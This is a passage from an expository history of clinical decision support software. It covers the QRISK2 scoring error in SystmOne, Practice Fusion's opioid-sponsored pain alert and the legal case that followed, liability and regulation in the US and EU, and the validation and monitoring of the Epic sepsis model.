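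The score matters most when it is close to a treatment threshold. Since 2014, national guidance has recommended offering statins, which lower cholesterol, to people whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. Before that, the threshold was 20%.

In April 2016, TPP discovered that the calculator was misreading patients' records. General practices store diagnoses as codes, and QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets, so TPP had to match each code in one set to its equivalent in the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said some codes were missing from the calculator before it went into SystmOne, and that mistakes in the matching made the problem worse.

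NHS England explained the fault in a letter to practices that Pulse's *In full* reproduces. Scores dating back to 2009 could be wrong if the calculator had filled in its form automatically from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the facts themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used QRISK2 online. The error came from the connection to patients' records, the lack of which had been a problem for MYCIN and QMR.

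Suppose a patient's true risk is 12%, but the calculator fails to recognize the code for one of the patient's illnesses and reports 8%. The figure looks plausible, so the doctor does not offer a statin. In 2012 the same mistake would not have changed the doctor's decision, because both figures were then below the threshold for offering statins. A change in medical guidance could therefore make an old software fault more harmful.

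TPP estimated that the errors had affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. NHS England said an average practice might need to review about 100 patients, so TPP's total may count only patients selected for review, not everyone who ever had a wrong score.

Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, had TPP switch the calculator off. In June, the MHRA (2016) announced that TPP had fixed the problem. It said that scores might have been too high or too low, that the overall risk to the affected patients was low, and that patients should keep taking their medicines. This agrees with TPP's finding that most of the errors were small. But even if the average risk was low, a few patients near a treatment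 threshold could have been seriously harmed, and the MHRA did not say how many patients had missed treatment they should have had.

### Reviewing the old scores

Correcting the calculator did not correct the decisions that doctors had already made with it. TPP produced lists of patients with a newly calculated score, and NHS England told practices to review four groups, in this order:

- patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that called for statins whatever their score
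- patients not on statins whose score had gone from below 10% to between 10% and 20%
- patients on statins whose score had gone from 10% or more to below 10%
- patients with untreated high blood pressure whose score had gone from below 20% to 20% or more

The new scores used the latest patient data, so they could not show what the old scores should have been. A patient whose score rose from 8% to 12% might only have grown older. Statins had also lowered the cholesterol, and therefore the scores, of patients already taking them, so nobody could tell what their risk would have been without treatment. NHS England suggested explaining this uncertainty to these patients and letting them choose whether to stay on the drug or try going without it.

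Many reviews needed only a look at the record or a phone call, but each required judgement. Grant Ingrams, of a family doctors' computing committee, said in Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) that a doctor had to work out whether a correct score would have changed the decision at the time.

The following year, NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient as a contribution to costs. TPP funded the payments, which could total at most about £1.8 million nationally. In return, each practice had to review each affected patient's record, tell patients about any new plan and start any necessary treatment by the end of October 2017. It also had to sign a declaration confirming that it had dealt with any risk from the error.

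TPP paid a small fixed sum, while the doctors took on clinical responsibility for putting things right. The company had said in 2016 that SystmOne presented the calculator "as an advisory tool". Doctors use a calculator because they cannot work out in their heads whether a risk is 8% or 12%, so their judgement offers less protection against a wrong score than that description suggests. A doctor could have caught the error only by comparing the facts on the form with the patient's record.

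### An opioid maker's pain alert

Practice Fusion, based in San Francisco, gave its record software to doctors for free. Drug companies provided part of its income by paying it to create alerts. In January 2020 it admitted the facts of one such deal, which are set out in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The *Statement of Facts* calls the customer "Pharma Co. X", a maker of extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that act over many hours. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, identified the company as Purdue Pharma.

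The companies first discussed a tool to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but did not pursue it. By 2015 the opioid maker worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at those taking short-acting ones. One of its employees calculated that the alert would bring in 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The same employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

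Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the opioid maker agreed to pay Practice Fusion $959,700. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the company's products. But the company's marketing staff helped design the project and asked for extended-release opioids to appear among the treatment options. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved the change.

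The finished product had three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. The second suggested a questionnaire about the severity and effects of the pain. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. The third advised the doctor to make a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

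The doctor then chose from a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. Another entry was opioid therapy, with short-acting and extended-release drugs listed in brackets.

Each treatment on that menu suits some patients, but the alert offered extended-release opioids to patients who should not have had them and left out the relevant cautions. Its designers had read the guidelines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in March 2016. The CDC preferred treatments other than opioids for chronic pain. Doctors who did start an opioid were to choose a short-acting one, and to use extended-release drugs only for severe, continuous pain after at least a week of daily short-acting treatment. Under the alert's rules, a patient who scored 4 for a sprained ankle and 4 again for toothache two months later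 could get the full menu.

The alerts began on 6 July 2016. By the end of November they had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. In a December presentation, Practice Fusion told its client, the opioid maker, that there had been a "general shift" from short-acting to extended-release opioids. The same presentation showed that extended-release opioids were the least effective of the treatments it compared, with pain falling in only 39% of patients. A lawyer for the client had reservations and considered pausing the program, but it continued. By spring 2019 the alerts had appeared about 230 million times, at a price of less than half a cent each.

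Alert fatigue would not have ruined this plan, because the sponsor could profit even if doctors dismissed nearly every alert. The projected gain of 2,777 patients is about one in 2,700 of those the alerts reached in the first five months. A hospital therefore could not have judged the harm from an override rate close to 100%.

Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison does not measure the alerts' effect, because doctors with more patients in pain would have seen more alerts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway. The *Statement of Facts* gives no figure for extra prescriptions or for patients harmed.

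### The settlement of 2020

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) divides it as follows:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25,398,300 |
| Forfeiture | $959,700 |
| Civil settlement | $118,642,000 |
| **Total** | **$145,000,000** |

The forfeiture equals the price of the contract. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlement resolved allegations about the pain alert and thirteen other alerts for drug companies, as well as claims that Practice Fusion had obtained government certification by misrepresenting what its software could do. Apart from what the company admitted in the criminal case, these remain allegations.

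The Practice Fusion case was the first criminal case against a vendor of electronic health records. Prosecutors filed two felony charges and agreed to drop them after three years if the company kept to the terms. It had to publish documents about the scheme on a website and have an independent organization approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

Practice Fusion had not come forward voluntarily. Prosecutors recorded that it began to cooperate only when they were ready to bring charges, and VTDigger reports that the alerts stopped only at that point. The Department of Justice's *United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations* records that a later dispute over whether the company was keeping to the agreement ended in 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension. The company denied any breach.

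Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which prohibits taking payment to recommend something that a federal health program may pay for. They did not have to show that the alert had injured a patient. But if Practice Fusion had written the same menu carelessly, with no sponsor, that law would not have applied. An injured patient would have had to sue under negligence or product liability law, which is much harder to use against software.

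### The professional between software and patient

Ridgely and Greenberg (2012), in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, explain how American law would divide responsibility for an injury involving decision support. To win a negligence case against a doctor, a patient must prove that the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the patient harm. The usual standard of care is what a prudent physician would have done in the same circumstances.

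Legal commentators expect courts to hold doctors liable if they follow a program's bad advice without questioning it and treat a patient improperly, even if the mistake was in the program's medical database. The doctor is supposed to use the program as an aid and make the decision independently.

Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. According to Ridgely and Greenberg, no court had applied this rule to computer software as of 2012. They thought software makers would also benefit from something like the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a drug company meets its duty to patients by giving the prescribing doctor adequate warnings. The reasoning is that the doctor understands both the drug and the patient and can weigh one against the other.

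Hospitals have their own duties, including taking reasonable care to maintain equipment. A patient who sues a hospital for its own negligence must show that it knew, or should have known, about the problem. A hospital is unlikely to know about a silent failure, so the case would probably depend on whether it should have been checking.

The doctrine of the learned intermediary depends on the doctor having enough information to judge the advice. Doctors who saw the pain alert could reject any treatment on the menu, but nothing suggests they knew that an opioid maker's marketing staff had helped write the alert. A vendor that conceals this has a weak claim that the doctor's judgement protected the patient.

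QRISK2 illustrates a different obstacle, proving what caused the harm. Suppose treatment would have reduced a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 12% to 9%. Among 100 such patients who missed treatment because of a wrong score, 12 would have a heart attack or stroke, and treatment would have prevented 3 of these. Each of the 12 could show only a 25% chance that the wrong score caused theirs, but civil courts usually require more than 50%. Such an error can cause many heart attacks without any one patient being likely to win in court.

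### Why vendors warn about everything

Drug-interaction software produces so many useless warnings partly because its makers are afraid of being sued. Ridgely and Greenberg report that vendors' lawyers said a missing interaction could become the focus of a claim, and that vendors responded with lists that include far too many interactions. A patient injured by a drug pair the vendor omitted would have an obvious complaint. But when a doctor misses an important alert among hundreds of trivial ones, the records show that the software gave the warning and the doctor dismissed it.

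Vendors also used contracts to protect themselves. Their agreements often barred hospitals from changing the severity of warnings, disclaimed any warranty and included "hold harmless" clauses, which protected the vendor even if the user had followed its instructions exactly. *Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce alert fatigue* (Kesselheim et al., 2011) found that vendors sharply limited changes to alerts because they feared liability for removed warnings.

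Excessive warnings probably do not make vendors safer in court. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a patient could call the excess a design defect, since it makes useful alerts easy to miss. They could not tell whether too many alerts or too few carried the greater legal risk, because there were almost no cases. Their first searches of two national databases of verdicts and settlements found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims about drug interactions, while a search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000 results. Their searches of appeal decisions, which set precedents, found none that depended on an interaction alert.

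Doctors have somewhat more reason for concern. In two appeal cases, courts found doctors negligent for failing to consider warnings in a standard printed drug reference. Ignoring a warning that appears on screen while prescribing would be harder to excuse, and the software records every warning a doctor dismisses.

Ridgely and Greenberg considered having professional societies agree on a shorter list of clinically important drug interactions. If enough hospitals adopted it, courts might treat it as part of the standard of care, and a vendor could leave out trivial warnings with less fear of liability. In the Netherlands, all prescribing systems already used a national database of drug interactions. In the United States, experts working on such a list struggled to agree on what belonged in it. The list would also need regular revision, and it is unclear who would pay for that.

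### What courts have decided

More cases had reached the courts by 2024. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases fell into three main groups.

In the first group of cases, software for managing care had harmed patients. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, doctors mistakenly believed they had scheduled a medication, and the court upheld a claim that the software's user interface was defective. In another case, patients accused a hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope, so poor maintenance may also be grounds for a lawsuit.

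The second group concerned doctors who had consulted software about a patient. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), physicians accepted a heart-screening program's "normal" result for a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The result was wrong, and the patient died within weeks. The court let the case against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have examined the result more carefully or reached the right conclusion themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence, a contract between two businesses that the patient had never signed, gave physicians the final decision.

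The third group of cases involved software in devices such as infusion pumps and surgical robots. Patients often lost because they could show that the software had failed but could not identify the flaw in its design.

That requirement could be even harder to meet with learned systems. An expert witness could explain the QRISK2 error to a court by pointing to the codes that TPP had matched wrongly, but a large learned model may have no single faulty line. Mello and Guha add that such models can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, so it is difficult to prove that a doctor should have known the answer was unreliable for a particular patient.

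They found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a simple program could affect claims about a learned model. Decisions from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to have changed this. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a legal outlook for 2026, still uses *Sampson* to show how a licence can protect a developer.

Buyers may have more power than they did in 2012. Mello and Guha say that many AI developers now compete for hospital contracts. They advise hospitals to make developers pay for errors in a model's output, while hospitals pay for their own misuse of the model. Small clinics may find it harder to get such terms.

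### Which software US regulators leave alone

Lawsuits come after an injury, whereas device regulation can require evidence before a product reaches patients. Much decision support in the United States is exempt from it. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or published guidelines.
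3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration applies these conditions. The agency's examples cover several kinds of system in this history:

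| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Drug-interaction warnings | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Reminders for screening or routine blood tests | Exempt, on the same condition |
| Long-term heart-risk score based on ordinary clinical facts | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Score for heart risk over the next 24 hours | Medical device |
| Program that finds rhythm disorders on an ECG | Medical device |
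| Alarm for stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Medical device |

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and which patients supplied the data. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected information for the doctor. Such a warning might not have exposed the QRISK2 error, because when software doesn't recognize the code for a diagnosis, the patient can appear not to have it.

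Learned systems can qualify on the same terms. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It counts as a device because the doctor cannot find out which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or what most influenced its recommendation.

The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions as a device because doctors would not have time to review its reasoning. It gives automation bias as a reason, citing a single 2004 conference paper on aerospace, although there is now much medical evidence that doctors accept wrong advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

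The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version it replaced. Software that gives a single recommendation still does not meet the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define the phrase. A developer could therefore decide that the one option its program recommends is the only appropriate one, and a doctor who sees no alternatives has less reason to look for them.

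The fourth condition requires only that the doctor be able to review the advice. Nobody has to measure whether doctors do so, or whether they catch errors. The FDA's recommendations on independent review focus on data and methods and do not cover who paid for the advice. A vendor could cite the medical sources for a menu like Practice Fusion's and still conceal why one of the options was there.

### Transparency rules and the European approach

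Since January 2025, separate American rules have required vendors that want federal certification for their record software to let users see information about the decision support it supplies, including who developed and funded that support. For predictive models, vendors must also describe the training data and the test results. These rules could help a hospital that has staff to read the information, but a doctor is unlikely to open it during a consultation. In December 2025, the government proposed removing the requirements for AI models.

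The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that software which checks a patient's prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, although the FDA treats similar software as exempt. Under the EU's current device regulation, most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment must be assessed by an outside body. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for learned systems that need this assessment, including human oversight that takes automation bias into account. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties.

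A new European product liability directive also changes who can be sued. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the product was defective. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so a licence like the one in *Sampson* would not protect it. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the software safe.

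## The Epic sepsis model: a learned system used as a hospital alert

Like HELP, the Epic Sepsis Model runs inside a hospital's record system and alerts staff without a doctor having to consult it. But Epic fitted the model to the records of past patients instead of having medical experts write its rules. The model is meant to estimate who is about to develop sepsis.

About one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treating sepsis early saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at first whether a patient has it. Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine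 learning model in health care.

### How the score becomes an alert

The first version was a penalized logistic regression. Its inputs included demographic, laboratory, radiology and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. In a logistic regression, each fact about the patient adds a fixed weight to a total, *z*, or subtracts one from it. A formula then turns the total into a risk:

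risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

Fitting a model means choosing the weights that make its predictions best match past patients' outcomes. Penalized fitting also counts large weights against a solution, so the model relies less on coincidences in the old records.

Suppose, using invented weights, that every patient starts at −5, a fever adds 1.2 and a fast heartbeat adds 0.8. A patient with both has a total of −3 and a risk of 4.7%. If a doctor then orders an antibiotic and the order adds 1.0, the total rises to −2 and the risk to 11.9%.

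Epic's software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms. The University of Michigan's hospital used a threshold of 6. In the invented example, the antibiotic order would push the patient's score over that threshold, so the alert would arrive after the doctor had suspected an infection.

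The Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors' actions also shaped the records it learned from. To train the model, Epic needed past cases of sepsis and the time each began. According to Michigan's account, Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and counted each as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Hospitals bill for sepsis differently, and clinicians miss some cases altogether.

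### The Michigan test of 2021

In 2021 Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these, or about 7%. The researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to the one Medicare and the CDC use, and did not count alerts as successes if they came after a clinician had intervened.

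The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

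At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, rather than the 63% that MedCity News (2021) inferred from the result. That is still poor, because a program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93% of the time.

The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 others who did, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it correctly flagged. They had not treated the other 183 in time, which is one such patient for every 38 stays flagged.

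Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently. But a hospital that buys an early-warning system needs to know how it performs before doctors recognize sepsis, and Michigan's test came closer to measuring that.

Dutta and colleagues report that, in a later study by Kamran and colleagues, the Epic sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only scores from before treatment began were counted. An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model may have been picking up doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

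The model's accuracy also varied from place to place, as the Leeds program's had. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

### COVID-19 and dataset shift

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts the model would have produced at Michigan and three other health systems. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

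| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 ÷ 6,634). The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day.

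The study did not measure accuracy, so its counts do not show whether those alerts were wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, but hospitals had mostly designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt unsuitable treatment.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues were more certain that the alerts at Michigan were false. They blamed dataset shift, the mismatch between old and new patients that also affected the Leeds program. They argued that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

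Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a fever and fast breathing used to have bacterial sepsis. Another 100 patients now arrive with the same signs, caused by COVID-19, and only 2 of them have bacterial sepsis. With the same software and accurate inputs, the model still calculates a 20% risk, but the true risk for the whole group is now 22 in 200, or 11%.

Most shifts are less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues divide the causes of these shifts into changes in technology, in patients and their setting, and in behaviour. For example, hospitals recorded sepsis more often when payment rules gave them a financial reason to, which changed the data without any change in patients' health.

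### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied in 2021 that Michigan's analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said that Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model already missed 67% of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more. It would not have changed the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also denied that the model was secret, since its customers could see the full formula.

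The second version, released in 2022, dealt with several of the criticisms. It consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. Hospitals can also train the model on their own records.

Many hospitals were slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, Epic said 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. A later meta-analysis put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65, but Epic told TechTarget that most of the included studies had tested first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

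The fairest comparison comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who ran both versions on the same patients. Their study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first trained the new version on its own records. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

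| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the other sites, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, when the new version's scores are unreliable. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity drops from 60% to about 42%.

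Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained second version of the model at the Mass General Brigham hospital system. It ran during 198,494 visits in 2024, but clinicians never saw the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other definitions that US agencies use. At a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, the model flagged 21% of all visits, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

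The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the same study, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

Results can look much worse when researchers judge the alerts as staff receive them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model, without local training, at three hospitals in the Boston area. Using each patient's peak score, the study found an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When it checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, the AUC was 0.62 and only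 about 4% of alerts were correct.

Muting repeat alerts is a common way to reduce alert fatigue, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the model's AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress a later correct alert.

These studies do not show how much local training helps, because none of the three compared the model with and without it at the same hospital. The locally trained versions had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 when researchers judged individual scores over 4 to 12 hours, compared with 0.62 for the version without local training, but the studies had different patients and calculated AUC differently. When researchers used only each patient's peak score, the version without local training did about as well as the others.

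They also did not measure whether the second version improves patients' health. For the first version, Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. They warn that staff may also have begun to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. A different Epic score, for patients who are getting worse for any reason, has had a promising result. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the odds of death among high-risk patients fell by 18% at 11 hospitals where the score's alerts went straight to rapid response teams. As with HELP's nurses, the benefit may depend on having staff ready to respond to the alerts.

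### When alerts change the records

An alert that leads doctors to prevent sepsis can look like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose 100 patients score above the threshold, and 30 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 10 of those cases. The records then contain 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 30%. A model retrained on these records will underestimate the risk for similar patients, and some of them may no longer set off an alert.

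The opposite error is also possible, because doctors' actions are part of the definition of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it in 2026, a patient had a suspected infection if doctors took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt both. Suppose that 15 of the other 70 patients have failing organs for some other reason, and the alerts lead doctors to test and treat them for infection. The records will count them as sepsis cases too, raising the total from 20 to 35 and making the model look more accurate than it was.

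Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived. But all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version, so their earlier records could contain the same distortions. The rate could also have stayed steady because two errors cancelled each other out.

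A silent trial avoids the problem, since nobody can react to a score they have not seen, but it is hard to arrange once a hospital relies on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care. A hospital could also withhold some alerts at random, as the HELP researchers did in their trial. That would leave a group of records unaffected by the alerts for testing and retraining, although the hospital would have to justify withholding a warning it believed to be useful.

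### Who checks the models

By 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive models linked to their record systems, according to Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Four-fifths of these hospitals had models from the company that supplied their records. The survey asked what they checked:

| | All or most models | Some or few models | Any models |
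|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 82% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 74% |
| Performance after installation | 58% | 20% | 79% |

The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding. Most of the remaining hospitals answered "don't know", including 18% on the question about performance after installation. The person answering was usually the chief information officer, so at those hospitals the executive in charge of the software did not know whether anyone was monitoring the models.

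The University of Minnesota gives lower figures of 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. These seem to come from the 2023 survey and to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. Chang and colleagues report 63% and 44% for those hospitals.

Both sets of figures probably make hospitals in general look better than they are. Only 51% of those invited in 2024 responded, and they were describing their own work. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check models on their own patients, and they may also find it hardest to pay for a data scientist.

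Three-quarters of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluating models. Two-thirds named a special committee, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Sharing responsibility can bring in more expertise, but it can also let each group assume that another is checking the models.

The survey did not establish how often hospitals checked their models. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions described improvised methods. One clinical informaticist recalled that nobody had monitored anything about five years earlier, and that the first standard was a check at least once a year. A yearly check would have been little use in April 2020, when the share of patients with alerts more than doubled within weeks. Nurses noticed the increase, but missing alerts could have gone unreported, as they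 did at the Brigham.

These studies provide little evidence on how often to retrain. Dutta and colleagues tested a model trained on records from the first five months of 2023 and found no decline in its accuracy over five and a half months. It still performed well on patients more than a year later. But they used one version throughout, and neither they nor Wong and colleagues compared retraining schedules. Finlayson and colleagues advise retraining in response to particular events, such as a new treatment, a new coding system or the arrival of a different group of patients, but a hospital has to notice these events before it can act on that advice.

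### Editing a rule and retraining a model

When staff at the Brigham found the outdated amiodarone code, they corrected the rule the next day. Repairing a learned model can be as quick if it only needs a new threshold, but changing the threshold affects the number of alerts and not how the model ranks patients.

Recalibration also corrects the risks without changing the ranking. If the odds of sepsis have halved for every kind of patient, the maintainer can subtract 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) from every total. In the invented example, the risk for the patient with a total of −2 falls from 11.9% to 6.3%, and the risk for the patient with a total of −3 falls from 4.7% to 2.4%. The maintainer needs only enough recent cases to estimate the new risk. Subtracting the same amount from every total would not have solved the problem that Finlayson and colleagues describe, because fever had become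 a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis while other signs may have kept their value.

Retraining can reduce the weight of fever, but it can also change every other weight. Any patient in the hospital may then get a different score, so somebody has to retest the whole model. By contrast, a new ripple-down rule in a Sydney laboratory could affect only patients whom one existing rule already handled.

At Mass General Brigham, for example, staff started with a model structure and list of inputs that Epic had fixed. They matched each input to the hospital group's own records, trained the model on about 250,000 visits, and then ran the silent trial before considering clinical use.

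The matching of inputs needs maintenance even if nobody retrains the model. In the Mass General Brigham version, the model treats a missing entry for oxygen treatment as room air. If a software update cut off the oxygen data, the model would still score patients who needed extra oxygen, but their scores would probably be lower. A rule that lost its only input might stop firing altogether, which would show in a chart of alert counts, but a small drop in many patients' scores would be much harder to see.

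Retraining also requires records of the new situation. In April 2020, Michigan had less than four weeks of records on COVID-19 patients, and doctors were still learning what the disease did to patients. A programmer could have quickly added a written rule to block sepsis alerts for anyone with COVID-19, but that might have hidden bacterial infections in those patients. The hospital instead switched off the alerts for everyone, including patients without COVID-19, for whom the model may have been working no worse than before.

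## Language-model assistants in clinics: upkeep and oversight

The Epic sepsis model produces a single number, whereas a language-model assistant reads a clinician's notes and answers in sentences. Hospitals can train the second version of the Epic model on their own patients' data, but an assistant usually runs on a supplier's general-purpose model. A clinic can rewrite the instructions it sends to that model, but it has little control over what the model learned or how long the supplier keeps it running. Trials using deliberately wrong advice have shown that these assistants can mislead doctors. Some of the best evidence on their everyday use comes from a group of clinics in Kenya.

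### AI Consult at Penda Health

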